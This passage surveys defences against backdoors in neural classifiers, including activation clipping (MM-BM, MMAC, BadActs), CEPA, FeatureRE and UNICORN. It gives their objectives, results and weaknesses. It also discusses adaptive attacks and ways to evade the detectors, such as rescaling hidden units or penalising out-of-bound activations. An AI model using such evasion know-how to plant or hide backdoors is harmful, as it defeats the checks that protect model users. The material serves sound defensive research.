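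MM-BM, the repair method that accompanies MM-BD, replaces each activation $a$ with $\min(a,z)$, using a separate bound $z$ for every unit. It searches for the vector of bounds with the smallest Euclidean norm that leaves the logits of clean images nearly unchanged. Clipping has the same effect at any scale if $z$ is scaled with the unit, but the penalty on the size of $z$ depends on scale because it is strongest for units that happen to have large values.

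Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023) replace that penalty in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*. Their method, MMAC, limits the largest margin that any image can give a class, and it finds the images by gradient ascent from random starting points. The objective depends on the bounds only through the logits, so rescaling a unit along with its bound leaves the objective unchanged. However, they start all the bounds at 1, which reintroduces some dependence on scale. They mention starting from the largest clean activations as an alternative.

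The table gives average attack success rates on CIFAR-10 models, in per cent. MM-BM appears in the paper as MMBM.

| Trigger | No defence | MM-BM | MMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard (faint, whole image) | 99.26 | 81.77 | 26.19 |
| BadNets patch | 99.41 | 1.49 | 2.21 |
| Blended patch | 95.08 | 3.45 | 4.00 |
| WaNet | 96.25 | 9.85 | 4.24 |
| Input-aware | 94.26 | 1.57 | 1.70 |

The BadNets patch drives some units far above what clean images produce, and clipping almost disables it. The chessboard trigger changes pixel values by 3 out of 255 and raises activations only slightly above clean levels. MMAC's average of 26.19% for that trigger has a standard deviation of 36.49 points, so the repair failed on some models. MMAC's bounds also lowered the accuracy of clean models from 91.41% to 87.47%.

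An extension of MMAC compares an image's margin before and after clipping its activations to the bounds, and treats an unusually large drop as a sign of a trigger. This test lowered the chessboard trigger's success rate to 0.45%, but it can work only once triggered images arrive.

These results make the same bounds hard to use in trigger inversion. Clipping works because the trigger's activations lie outside the clean range, so a search confined to that range would exclude them. In the toy classifier, limiting the dog unit to its clean maximum of 4 rules out the planted trigger at 7. Doubling the limit to 8 admits it, but also admits the false trigger at 7 in the clean version of the model. For a trigger like the chessboard, a limit near the clean maximum might exclude little of the true solution, but the trigger's activations hardly stand out from normal ones.

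Later methods change the form of the bounds or the data used to set them. Units that can output large negative values also need a lower limit. In a network with such units, MMAC with limits on both sides cut the patch's success rate from 99.98% to 4.77%. *BadActs* (2024) applies the same idea to text classifiers. It learns for each neuron the narrowest interval that preserves performance on clean text, and pulls abnormal activations back into that interval. *PAD-FT* (2024) needs no separate clean set, because it learns upper bounds from a subset of data that it purifies itself. Any triggered images left in that subset would presumably loosen the bounds where they need to be tight.

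An attacker who knows about the bounds can train the model to keep triggered activations within them. Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty on triggered activations that exceed the clean bounds. At the strongest setting, the attack succeeded 53.08% of the time after MMAC, but the model's accuracy before any defence had fallen to 77.77%, low enough to arouse suspicion. With a mild penalty, accuracy was 88.68% and the attack still succeeded 15.76% of the time. The extension that compares margins kept the attack's success rate below 6% at every setting.

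### Looking for a shared change in activations

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CEPA*, set no limit on activations. They change the input image and observe which activations result, so every vector they consider is reachable. Each clean image $x$ gets its own change $\delta_x$, and the changes must have nearly the same effect $\mu$ at the chosen hidden layer. For a candidate target class $c$ and the clean images $X$ of the other classes, the method minimises

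$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\Big(-\log p_c(x+\delta_x)\;+\;\lambda\,\big\|A(x+\delta_x)-A(x)-\mu\big\|^2\Big),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $c$. A patch or a warp changes each picture differently, but the network may turn those changes into one common signal. In a class without a backdoor, the $\delta_x$ should be ordinary adversarial perturbations with no reason to agree.

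The optimisation starts with every $\delta_x$ at zero. It takes a gradient step on the images, clips the pixels to the valid range, and sets $\mu$ to the average activation change. If more than 90% of the images reach class $c$ for five steps in a row, $\lambda$ rises by a factor of 1.5 to enforce closer agreement, and if fewer do, it falls by the same factor. The search ends when the average size of the $\delta_x$ has not decreased for 50 steps while the success rate stays above 90%. The objective does not penalise large image changes, but starting from zero and stopping this way are supposed to keep them small.

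An unusually large $\|\mu\|$ and an unusually small ratio $\sigma/\|\mu\|$ are then both signs of a backdoor, where $\sigma$ measures how much the individual activation changes vary around $\mu$. Li and colleagues compare the classes using the same index as Neural Cleanse, with a threshold of 2. They used ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10, one for each column below, and ten clean images per class.

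| Layer and quantity | Patch | WaNet | Chessboard | Blend | Clean model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, $\|\mu\|$ | 27.47 | 7.11 | 7.48 | 7.25 | 0.50 |
| 5, $\sigma/\|\mu\|$ | 2.54 | 4.12 | 5.72 | 2.25 | 0.23 |
| 13, $\|\mu\|$ | 9.13 | 4.10 | 0.23 | 3.91 | 0.75 |
| 13, $\sigma/\|\mu\|$ | 3.58 | 2.72 | 0.34 | 1.71 | 2.02 |

The index at layer 5 separates all four backdoored models from the clean one, including the chessboard model, which clipping handled poorly. At layer 13, the chessboard model no longer stands out. Li and colleagues suggest running several layers and reporting a backdoor if any index reaches 2, but that rule would flag the clean model, whose index of 2.02 they call borderline. The choice of layer matters even more in a VGG-16 network trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, where the index for $\|\mu\|$ is 28.44 at layer 5 and 0.52 at layer 10. They attribute this drop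 to the ordinary signal for the target class, which they say dominates near the output.

Both quantities also add up activations from units with unrelated scales. Multiplying the whole layer by one factor doesn't change the ratio or the comparison between classes, but rescaling units separately does. An attacker could enlarge the activations of a unit that the trigger doesn't affect until they dominate the sums. Dividing each unit's change by its standard deviation on clean images would prevent this for any unit that varies on those images.

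To check whether $\mu$ describes the planted trigger, Li and colleagues searched for changes to new images that moved their activations from $A(x)$ to $A(x)+\mu$. The altered images reached the target class 91.11% of the time for the patch, 88.89% for Blend, 81.11% for WaNet and 93.33% for the chessboard, compared with 91.53% to 97.31% for the planted triggers. For the patch, the recovered change appeared in the right corner of the image but didn't look like the original. The paper reports no corresponding rate for a clean model, where changes tailored to each image might also succeed often.

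The search took about two hours for a CIFAR-10 model, which takes about 20 minutes to train, and 40 hours for the CIFAR-100 model. A shorter conference version, *Backdoor Inversion in Neural-Activation Space* (2025), reports that the approach compares favourably with a range of published defences.

Li and colleagues also tried an attack designed to make the trigger's activation changes differ from one another. The attacker had to poison half the training set, and the resulting model had a benign accuracy of 83% and an attack success rate of only 75%. CEPA detected it easily, with an index of 46.36. However, the attack scattered the changes at the second-to-last layer, while CEPA was applied at layer 5, so the experiment did not test an attack that scatters them at the layer the defender searches.

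## How does FeatureRE tie the hidden trigger to a real input?

CEPA gives each clean image its own change and pushes the changes to agree at the hidden layer. FeatureRE, which Wang and colleagues published two years earlier, trains one small network to alter all the images, then computes the hidden trigger from the altered images' activations. The optimiser therefore can't set the pattern $t$ directly. To raise a value in $t$, it has to find a change to the images that makes the feature extractor produce the higher value.

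### Triggered images agree on a few units

FeatureRE rests on the observation that a backdoor trigger works on different images, such as a cat and a lorry, so whatever the network computes from the trigger must lead to the target class regardless of the rest of the image. Wang and colleagues infer that triggered images share nearly the same values on a small set of units, while the other units still respond to the cat or the lorry.

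They looked for this pattern in ResNet18 classifiers for CIFAR-10 with six kinds of backdoor: the BadNets patch, a colour filter, WaNet, the SIG stripes, the input-aware attack and a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training images keep their correct labels. For each attack they plotted the activations of the last convolutional layer in three dimensions. The two horizontal axes come from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the activations of clean images vary most. For the vertical axis they picked the 3% of units that matter most to the backdoor, using SHAP, which estimates how much each unit contributes to an output. The height of each point is the length of the vector of those units' activations. In all six plots most triggered images lie at about the same height and form a flat sheet, while the clean images do not.

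The plots are suggestive, but the vertical axis compresses hundreds of units into one number. Two images with activations (3, 0) and (0, 3) on a pair of units would appear at the same height although they agree on neither. SHAP also selected the units for their role in the backdoor, which makes a common response more likely. The paper doesn't include the obvious control of plotting pictures of dogs on the units that matter most to the class "dog", which might form a sheet too.

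### Computing the pattern from altered images

Wang and colleagues describe the shared values with a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$ over hidden units:

$$H = \{a : m\odot a = m\odot t\}.$$

$H$ contains every activation vector that has the values in $t$ on the masked units. If $H$ describes a backdoor, the head $B$ should assign the target class to nearly every clean image after its activations on the masked units are replaced with those values.

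Searching for $m$ and $t$ directly would be the free search again, with all its false solutions. FeatureRE replaces $t$ with a quantity computed from images. A trigger generator $F$ turns each clean image $x$ into an altered image $F(x)$, and the pattern is the average activation of the altered images on the masked units:

$$t = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} m\odot A(F(x)).$$

The generator is a U-Net, an image-to-image network that compresses a picture and expands it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. It can therefore learn to paste a patch, apply a tint or shift pixels, and it can respond to each picture differently. The search looks for the generator and the mask together:

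$$\min_{F,\,m}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(c,\ B((1-m)\odot A(x)+m\odot t)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \|F(x)-x\|\le\tau_1,\qquad \mathrm{std}\big(m\odot A(F(x))\big)\le\tau_2,\qquad \|m\|\le\tau_3 .$$

In the toy classifier, an unconstrained search could change the classification from cat to dog by setting $a_2 = 7$. FeatureRE can use that value only if the generator makes images that produce it. In the clean model, even a perfect image of a dog raises unit 2 to at most 4, and inserting 4 there leaves cat ahead, 6 to 4. In the backdoored model, the generator can learn to produce the white square that raises unit 2 to 7, and inserting 7 changes the classification to dog.

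FeatureRE can therefore distinguish two models that the free search could not. But the toy example assumes that no small change to a picture pushes unit 2 past its natural range in the clean model. Adversarial examples make this assumption doubtful in real networks.

Computing $t$ from images also removes most of the scale problem. If someone rescales a unit, its value in $t$ changes by the same factor, so the defender doesn't have to decide which values are large.

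### The three limits

The limit $\tau_1$ on the change to the image is a mean squared error of 0.15. Wang and colleagues set this limit because attackers want triggered images to look like the originals. They measure the error after the usual preprocessing, which scales each colour value to the range from 0 to 1, subtracts the dataset's average and divides by a standard deviation of about 0.2 for CIFAR-10. In ordinary colour values, the limit is a root-mean-square change of about 20 levels out of 255. Most triggers in the experiments fall within it. For example, the 3×3 yellow patch that they use for BadNets produces an error of only about 0.05 when pasted onto a 32×32 picture of average colour.

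The mask may cover at most 5% of the units ($\tau_3$). Without this limit, the search could copy all the activations of a real dog into every picture.

The limit $\tau_2$ restricts how much the masked activations can vary across the altered images, with a default standard deviation of 0.25. This limit is needed because the formula for $t$ uses an average.

Suppose the mask selects one unit, and each unit of its activation adds 2 to the target class's lead over the true class. On each of three clean images, the other units leave the true class ahead by 3. One generator produces three altured images on which the masked unit has the values 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0. A second generator produces 0.2, 4.0 and 1.8. Both sets average 2.0, so $t = 2.0$ for both generators. Inserting this value into the masked unit on any of the clean images adds 4 to the target's lead, so the target wins by 1 and both generators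 succeed every time by this measure.

The second generator's first image, however, activates the unit at only 0.2. That adds 0.4 to the target's lead, far less than the 3 it needs, but this failure isn't visible in the average. The standard deviations are about 0.08 for the first set and 1.56 for the second, so a limit of 0.25 rejects the second generator and accepts the first, the only one that has found a consistent trigger.

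### How the search proceeds

Wang and colleagues run the search on pairs of a source class and a target class. A ten-class model has 90 such pairs. Training for each pair lasts up to 400 epochs, and in each epoch they draw a batch of clean images from the source class and make two updates.

The search first updates the generator while holding the mask fixed. The generator's loss is the objective above, plus a penalty if the image change exceeds $\tau_1$ and another if the standard deviation exceeds $\tau_2$. The gradient reaches the generator's weights through $t$, which depends on the altered images. The search then updates the mask while holding the generator fixed, and adds a penalty to the mask's loss if the mask's size exceeds $\tau_3$. As in Neural Cleanse, it raises and lowers the penalty weights to bring the result within the limits.

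Finally, the method inserts $t$ into the activations of the clean images and measures the share that the head assigns to the target class. If this exceeds 80%, FeatureRE reports the model as backdoored and records the pair of classes. Running 400 epochs on every pair would be slow, so Wang and colleagues use the scheduler from K-arm, which concentrates on the classes whose searches look most promising.

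FeatureRE also uses a step described only in the paper's appendix. It applies symmetric feature differencing, a separately published method, to distinguish recovered triggers that were planted from universal adversarial patterns, which push many images into a class although nobody planted them. These patterns are the main source of false alarms. The paper gives no results without this step, so how many false alarms the three limits prevent by themselves is unknown.

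### Repair by flipping signs

FeatureRE can also use a recovered mask to repair the network without retraining. It inserts a fixed operation between $A$ and $B$ that reverses the sign of every masked activation and leaves the others unchanged.

In the worked example, a value of 2.0 on the masked unit of a triggered image adds 4 points to the target class, which otherwise trails the true class by 3. After the flip, the unit subtracts 4 points from the target, and the true class wins by 7. Setting the unit to zero would also restore the right answer, with a margin of 3. The paper does not compare the two, so it's unclear whether the stronger flip is necessary. On a clean image the masked units should be nearly inactive, so flipping them changes little.

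ReLU units never output negative numbers, so no image could produce the negative activations that the repaired model runs on. This causes no problems in a ResNet18 split after its last convolutional layer, because the rest of the model only averages and adds the activations. If the rest of the model also contained hidden units, it could respond less predictably.

### A critical analysis of the formulation

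The criticisms below come from analyzing the formulas and the code, and the paper does not raise them. They concern what the method shows, and most would matter less if the search only had to work on the attacks its developers tested.

Wang and colleagues call $H$ a hyperplane, which strictly means the set of points that satisfy one linear equation. In their ResNet18, the last convolutional layer outputs 512 channels at 4×4 positions, or 8,192 activations for a CIFAR-10 image. A mask over 5% of them fixes about 410, so $H$ is an affine subspace with about 7,782 dimensions, whereas a hyperplane would have 8,191. Triggered images lie in $H$ only if they match about 410 separate values, so the claim that they do is much stronger than the plots of a single length can support.

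The definition also assumes that the mask contains only zeros and ones. In RUSSS's released code, *FeatureRE* (2022), a smooth function keeps every mask value strictly between 0 and 1. Taken literally, $m\odot a = m\odot t$ would then force $a$ to equal $t$ on every unit, however small its mask value. In practice, the mask blends two sets of activations, and the 5% limit applies to the sum of the mask values, so the search can give many units small mask values.

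The paper also describes backdoor features as "orthogonal" to benign ones. It measures no angle between vectors, and the argument concerns effects: changing what the picture shows should not alter the effect of the trigger. For the default split of ResNet18 this kind of independence is guaranteed. The head averages each channel over its 16 positions and applies one linear layer, so the logit of class $c$ after the insertion is

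$$z_c = \beta_c + \sum_{i\notin M} v_{ci}\,a_i + \sum_{i\in M} v_{ci}\,t_i ,$$

where $M$ is the set of masked units and $v_{ci}$ is the weight of unit $i$ for class $c$. The last sum is the same for every image. It would be the same in a clean model too, for any mask and any fixed values. Independence in the head therefore can't distinguish a backdoored model from a clean one. The evidence has to come from the other requirements, namely that a small change to the image produces those values consistently and that their sum outweighs everything else in the picture.

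The limit of 0.25 on the standard deviation depends on the scale of the activations, a problem that the computed pattern had avoided. If the unit in the worked example is rescaled by 0.1, the inconsistent values become 0.02, 0.40 and 0.18, and they pass because their standard deviation is only about 0.16. If it is rescaled by 10, the consistent values become 21, 19 and 20, and they fail because their standard deviation is 0.82. An attacker who enlarged the whole layer's activations tenfold could probably make the search reject the planted trigger as inconsistent. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean would prevent this, since the ratio is about 0.04 for the consistent values and 0.78 for the inconsistent ones at any scale.

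Another weakness is that the success test evaluates spliced activations, with the masked values taken from altered images and the rest from clean ones. The published algorithm never requires the model to assign $F(x)$ itself to the target class. Suppose the generator's changes also strengthen the evidence for the true class, so that the unmasked units favour it by 5 instead of 3. The masked unit adds only 4 towards the target class, so the model classifies the altered image correctly. FeatureRE would still count a success, because it takes the unmasked activations from the original image, where they favour the true class by only 3. The test also uses the clean images on which the search trained the generator, so it can't show whether a trigger works on other images.

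The limit on image change is also generous. Researchers who study adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 often allow a change of 8 levels per colour value, which is enough to fool most classifiers trained without protection. After preprocessing, such a change has a mean squared error of about 0.025, a sixth of what FeatureRE permits. A U-Net that alters each image individually could learn such changes for a clean model. FeatureRE makes this harder by requiring 5% of the units to produce the whole effect with nearly constant values, and by using the filter for adversarial patterns described in the appendix. None of the three limits requires valid colour values, although a low average error makes values far outside the valid range rare.

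### How the released code differs

The code addresses some of these criticisms with several steps that the paper's equation lacks. RUSSS begins with 100 epochs in which the altered images pass through the whole model, so the generator first learns to change the model's actual prediction. The search then switches to spliced activations. The first 100 epochs make it more likely that $F(x)$ works as a trigger, though the later epochs no longer enforce it.

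When the code splices, it combines the masked activations of a single altered image with the unmasked activations of a randomly drawn clean image, without the averaging. The trigger must therefore work alongside a different image's activations, which is close to what the original observation implies. In the worked example, even without a limit on the standard deviation, the second generator would reach the target on only two of three images and miss the 80% threshold.

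The loss in the code has another term, absent from the paper's objective, that discourages the generator from producing natural images of the target class. It penalises high cosine similarity between the average activations of the altered images and those of clean images of the target class. This is the only part of the search that deals directly with specificity. Like the limit on the standard deviation, it depends on how each unit is scaled.

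The code also tracks a combined score, which is the cosine similarity minus the success rate, plus any excess over the limits. Its configuration file sets a threshold of −0.75 for a score of this kind. If that threshold decides the verdict, even a trigger that always succeeds must have a similarity below 0.25.

The default limits also differ. The mask may cover 3% of the units instead of 5%, the standard deviation may reach 1 instead of 0.25, and the target success rate is 90% instead of 80%. The code also averages the standard deviation over the masked units, so a few units can vary widely without exceeding the limit if most of the others are steady. Implementing the method from the equation alone could give noticeably different results.

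### Detection results

Wang and colleagues compared FeatureRE with methods that search for triggers at the input, including ABS, K-arm and TABOR. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they tested 20 backdoored and 20 clean ResNet18 models. For WaNet on MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs), they used ten of each. They gave every method ten clean images per class and ran the competing methods with the settings from their original papers. Each cell below gives the number of backdoored models detected, then the number of clean models falsely flagged.

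| Dataset and attack | Backdoored models | ABS | K-arm | TABOR | FeatureRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, WaNet | 10 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 2 | 9 / 1 |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 10 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 0 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 20 | 18 / 0 | 20 / 0 | 20 / 3 | 20 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, filter | 20 | 13 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 3 | 18 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 20 | 11 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 18 / 1 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 20 | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 19 / 1 |

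FeatureRE found 92 of the 100 backdoored models, ABS 57, K-arm 40 and TABOR 36. Its accuracy over clean and backdoored models averages 93% across the six rows, the figure in Wang and colleagues' abstract. FeatureRE has no advantage on the plain patch, where K-arm classified all 40 models correctly. Its advantage comes from the filter, the warp and the input-aware attack. ABS detects filter triggers fairly well, probably because it has a search designed for them, but it fails on triggers that differ for every image.

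The experiment provides less evidence about false alarms. Each method's count of flagged clean models is the same in all four CIFAR-10 rows, which suggests that the four attacks shared one set of 20 clean models. If so, FeatureRE wrongly flagged 2 of 40 clean models in total. The detection rates also come from small samples. Detecting 18 of 20 backdoored models is compatible with a true rate of about 68% to 99%.

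The same paper compares FeatureRE with two methods that learn from examples to recognise backdoored models. Of 20 VGG-style models backdoored with WaNet, Universal Litmus Patterns detected 1 and FeatureRE detected 17. On a small convolutional network, a meta-classifier detected 16 of 20 backdoored models with four false alarms, while FeatureRE detected 18 with none.

FeatureRE does somewhat worse on further attacks. Out of ten backdoored CIFAR-10 models per attack, it found all ten with SIG stripes, nine with an attack that makes the model label each class as the next one, and eight with the clean-label attack. Wang and colleagues suspect that the clean-label attack heavily mixes benign and backdoor features, which would also explain its lower success rate of 86.94%. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, FeatureRE found four of five models backdoored with ISSBA, which hides a different faint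 noise pattern in each picture. Across five network architectures and seven attacks, detection accuracy never fell below 80% and averaged about 89% to 93% per architecture.

### How much the limits and the clean images matter

Loosening the mask or image limit raised false alarms, and tightening either made the method miss some backdoors. The limit on the standard deviation had a similar but smaller effect. The method found 17 of the 20 input-aware models at 0.10 and 19 at both 0.25 and 0.50. False alarms rose from one to two at 0.50. Accuracy was at least 90% at every limit tested, and Wang and colleagues call the method insensitive to these choices.

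That may not hold for a model from an unknown source whose activations are on a different scale. The defaults were also at least as accurate as every alternative in this comparison, and the paper doesn't describe choosing them on separate models, so the main results may be slightly optimistic.

Detection appears to need at least ten or so clean images per class. Accuracy drops markedly with fewer and hardly improves between 10 and 100. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, which is plausible because the U-Net has to learn a transformation from so few images. The search took an average of 530.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 8,934.5 seconds (about two and a half hours) on the ImageNet subset.

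### Repair results

The repair experiments cover five settings: WaNet on MNIST and GTSRB, and the filter, WaNet and input-aware attacks on CIFAR-10. Flipping the masked units reduced the average attack success rate from 96.76% to 0.26% and average benign accuracy from 94.6% to 94.4%. With the same ten images per class, NAD and I-BAU, which adjust the model's weights, left average success rates of 40.14% and 7.29% and lowered average accuracy to about 77% and 90%. On the MNIST models, I-BAU left a slightly lower success rate than FeatureRE, 0.22% against 0.63%, but lowered accuracy by more than four points.

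The repair test is better evidence that the mask is right than the detection results are, because it runs real triggered images through the entire model and so avoids the problem with spliced activations. On the CIFAR-10 WaNet models, flipping the masked units cut the attack success rate from 98.17% to 0.04% and lowered benign accuracy by only 0.05 points. A mask over unrelated units is unlikely to do this, though a control with randomly chosen units would have made the evidence stronger.

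The size of the mask matters more here than the other two limits. With 1% of the units flipped, the WaNet attack succeeded 57.75% of the time. At 2% it succeeded 0.50% of the time. At 7% it never succeeded, but benign accuracy had fallen from 91.79% to 90.08%. The trigger's effect in these models evidently extends over more than the 80 or so units that a 1% mask covers, but it doesn't need the full 410 that the default allows.

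Repairing the network successfully doesn't show that the generator has reproduced the attacker's trigger, because it may have found a different change to the image that activates the same units. For the filter, Blend and SIG attacks, Wang and colleagues show the altered images and their activations next to the real ones. They judge the activations to be close but don't report how closely they match. Other researchers later tested the match.

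### Why the last layer works best

CEPA found the chessboard backdoor at the fifth layer of a ResNet18 and lost it at the thirteenth. FeatureRE has the opposite preference. Averaged over the BadNets, filter, WaNet and input-aware attacks, its detection accuracy rises with the depth of the split:

| Split after convolutional layer | 9th | 11th | 13th | 15th | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average detection accuracy | 86.5% | 87.75% | 89.5% | 94.0% | 94.75% |

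The trend is less regular for individual attacks. For WaNet, the figure is 85% at the 9th layer, then 88%, then 85% again, and 93% at the last two splits. None of these attacks is as faint as the chessboard, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other.

Wang and colleagues explain the trend by citing earlier research in which deeper layers separate different features more cleanly. They also argue that if backdoor and benign features were still mixed at the last convolutional layer, the model would sometimes misclassify clean images or fail to respond to the trigger. If the attacker has avoided both problems, the two kinds of features should be separable by that layer, even if they aren't in earlier ones.

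The network's structure could also explain the trend. In a ResNet18, only a linear head follows the last convolutional layer, so inserting values from one picture into the activations of another can only add or subtract evidence. After the 9th layer, the spliced vector still passes through several nonlinear layers, which may respond to an unnatural combination in ways that no real picture would cause. This makes the success test less reliable there, even if the backdoor features are just as separate. The experiment's results fit both explanations. If the second accounts for much of the trend, the depth results support separability less strongly than Wang and colleagues believe. They went on to test an attack trained specifically to mix the two kinds of features.

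## How does UNICORN search for the space in which the trigger was planted?

FeatureRE's generator may change an image in any way that stays within its limits. A year later the same group published UNICORN, which uses a mask and pattern, as Neural Cleanse does, but applies them to a transformed version of the image. The idea is that a filter or warp that looks complicated in pixels might only overwrite a few values in a better-chosen representation.

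Wang and colleagues define a trigger as a mask $m$ and a pattern $t$, together with a map $\varphi$ that takes an image to another space and a map $\varphi^{-1}$ that brings it back, so that $\varphi^{-1}(\varphi(x)) = x$. The triggered image is

$$\tilde x = \varphi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\varphi(x) + m\odot t\big).$$

For a patch, $\varphi$ leaves the image unchanged, and the formula is the same as in Neural Cleanse. For a tint, $\varphi$ could convert each pixel's red, green and blue values into their average and the amounts by which red and blue differ from it. Suppose the trigger sets these two differences to +30 and −30 everywhere. A pixel with the colour (200, 100, 60) has an average of 120 and becomes (150, 120, 90). In another photograph, the pixel at the same position changes from (40, 80, 60) to (90, 60, 30). The two green values were 20 apart and are now 60 apart. A pixel-space mask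 and pattern cannot produce this change, because blending with a fixed colour cannot move two values further apart. After the conversion, the same two numbers describe the trigger at every pixel of every photograph.

The defender doesn't know $\varphi$, so UNICORN learns it. One U-Net, $P$, approximates $\varphi$, and another, $Q$, approximates $\varphi^{-1}$. UNICORN adjusts both networks together with the mask and the pattern, and it restarts the search for each possible target class.

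### The definition fits any change to an image

The definition is very general because $\varphi^{-1}$ only has to undo $\varphi$ on unaltered images. Suppose $\varphi$ appends a 0 to every image, and $\varphi^{-1}$ returns the image unchanged if the extra number is 0 and warped if it is 1. A mask that selects the extra number and a pattern value of 1 then produce the warp. The same construction could turn every photograph into a picture of a dog. UNICORN's U-Nets may not have a spare number to use, but neighbouring pixels are so similar that $P$ could probably encode the image in fewer values, leaving some free, and $Q$ could still restore it closely.

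UNICORN can represent warps only because $\varphi^{-1}$ need not be an exact inverse for altered images. If it were, applying a trigger with a mask of zeros and ones twice would have the same effect as applying it once, since the second application would only overwrite the same values again. That holds for an opaque patch, but applying WaNet twice bends the image further.

A definition that admits every transformation can't by itself distinguish a backdoor from anything else that fools the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that searching with it directly yields general transformations that are not specific to the planted backdoor, so the constraints have to narrow the search to those that are.

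### The constraints

With $\tilde x = Q\big((1-m)\odot P(x)+m\odot t\big)$, UNICORN minimises

$$\min_{P,\,Q,\,m,\,t,\,m'}\ \sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(c,\ f(\tilde x)\big)$$

under four requirements. The additional mask $m'$ selects hidden units.

| Requirement | Where it acts | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| $Q(P(x))$ is close to $x$ | Image | Difference below 0.01 |
| The mask $m$ is small | Transformed image | 10% of the values |
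| $\tilde x$ looks like $x$ | Image | SSIM above 0.85 |
| Disentanglement | Hidden activations | Loss below 0.5, with $m'$ over 10% of the units |

Unlike FeatureRE's published objective, this one requires the altered image itself to reach the target class.

Without the limit on $Q(P(x))$, the two networks could produce the trigger's effect by altering every image that passes through them, even with an empty mask.

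UNICORN limits the size of the mask, following Neural Cleanse's assumption that a trigger changes only a small part of the input. But UNICORN learns a new representation for each class, so a mask covering 10% of one is not comparable with a mask covering 10% of another. In the colour representation above, the tint would need a mask over two thirds of the values, so $P$ has to represent it more compactly. UNICORN reports a backdoor if the recovered trigger for any class succeeds on more than 90% of images, without comparing mask sizes.

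SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images in small windows. If the pixels in a window have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in one image, $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma^2$ in the other, and covariance $s$, the score is

$$\frac{(2\mu\tilde\mu+k_1)(2s+k_2)}{(\mu^2+\tilde\mu^2+k_1)(\sigma^2+\tilde\sigma^2+k_2)},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. The SSIM of the whole image is the average over its windows, and identical images score 1. Brightening a window from an average of 100 to 120 gives 0.98, even though a change of 20 levels is about the most that FeatureRE allows. Random noise of the same strength gives 0.89 in a textured window (standard deviation 40) and 0.39 in a smooth one (standard deviation 10). SSIM therefore suits filters, which shift colours but keep the structure of the picture.

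It is less effective against adversarial perturbations. Noise of 8 levels scores 0.98 and 0.80 in the same two windows, so a perturbation strong enough to fool an ordinary classifier could pass the limit of 0.85. The limit does keep the picture recognisable. When Wang and colleagues removed it, the main contents of the recovered images became hard to make out.

### Splicing two images at the hidden layer

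Disentanglement is the only requirement that applies to hidden activations. Wang and colleagues divide the activations of a triggered image into "compromised" ones, which respond to the trigger, and benign ones, which respond to the rest of the image. As in FeatureRE, the compromised activations should lead to the target class regardless of the benign ones.

To test this, UNICORN splices activations as FeatureRE's released code does, taking the masked ones from an altered image $\tilde x$ and all the others from a different clean image $x'$. It requires

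$$\ell\big(c,\ B\big(m'\odot A(\tilde x)+(1-m')\odot A(x')\big)\big) < 0.5 ,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the target class. Gradient descent chooses the hidden mask $m'$ along with everything else. The default split is again at the last convolutional layer.

Suppose the model favours "cat" over the target class by 3 points on a photograph of a cat. A planted trigger adds 5 points to the target through the masked units, so the target wins by 2. A blur adds 1 point through those units but also removes the evidence for the cat, so the target wins by 1. UNICORN then combines the masked activations with the remaining activations from a photograph of a lorry, which favour "lorry" over the target by 3. The target still wins by 2 with the trigger but loses by 2 with the blur. The requirement therefore rejects changes like the blur, which succeed by erasing what the picture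 shows.

Rescaling a hidden unit affects FeatureRE's limit on the standard deviation but not this requirement. The definition in the UNICORN paper also depends on scale, because it describes the compromised direction as the one in which the trigger changes the activations most, which would favour any unit with large values. The search avoids this problem by using the mask and the model's output instead. The paper also writes the requirement as a right angle between compromised and benign activations, but any mask of zeros and ones guarantees a right angle, so only the loss restricts the search.

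As evidence for the assumption, Wang and colleagues took a ResNet18 with a patch backdoor, kept the compromised activations and replaced the benign ones with those of 100 random clean images. The model still predicted the target class 95.32% of the time. They report this test only for the patch, which is probably the easiest case. They also considered using the "shortcuts" that backdoors leave in the connections between neurons, but the search would have to extract these at every step, which takes 373 seconds per model, compared with 0.36 seconds for the disentanglement loss.

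The search enforces each limit with a penalty that applies only while the limit is violated. The penalty's weight is 200 for reconstruction, 10 for mask size, 10 for SSIM and 1 for disentanglement. UNICORN therefore accepts any trigger within the limits, whereas Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest possible trigger.

### Success rates across networks

Wang and colleagues tested UNICORN on the eight attacks against which the pixel-based methods had performed so unevenly. They used nine network architectures, eight of them on CIFAR-10 and three on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, for a total of 88 combinations of attack, network and dataset. The defender again had ten clean images per class, and the success rates are for unseen test images.

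The paper's headline average is 95.60%, and the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from the research programme that funded the work, repeats it. This figure is the mean of four group averages: 96.37% for patches and other pixel patterns, 96.55% for filters, 95.55% for WaNet and 93.92% for BppAttack. A plain average over the 88 combinations is slightly higher, about 96.0%.

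On ResNet18 with CIFAR-10, the WaNet trigger that UNICORN recovers succeeds 99.95% of the time, compared with 61.90% to 64.86% for the pixel-based methods. UNICORN also does best on that network, averaging 98.3% over the eight attacks. For WaNet on the other CIFAR-10 networks, its success ranges from 84.45% on a Wide-ResNet34 to 100% on a DenseNet121. The comparison with other methods used only ResNet18, so UNICORN's advantage could be smaller on other networks.

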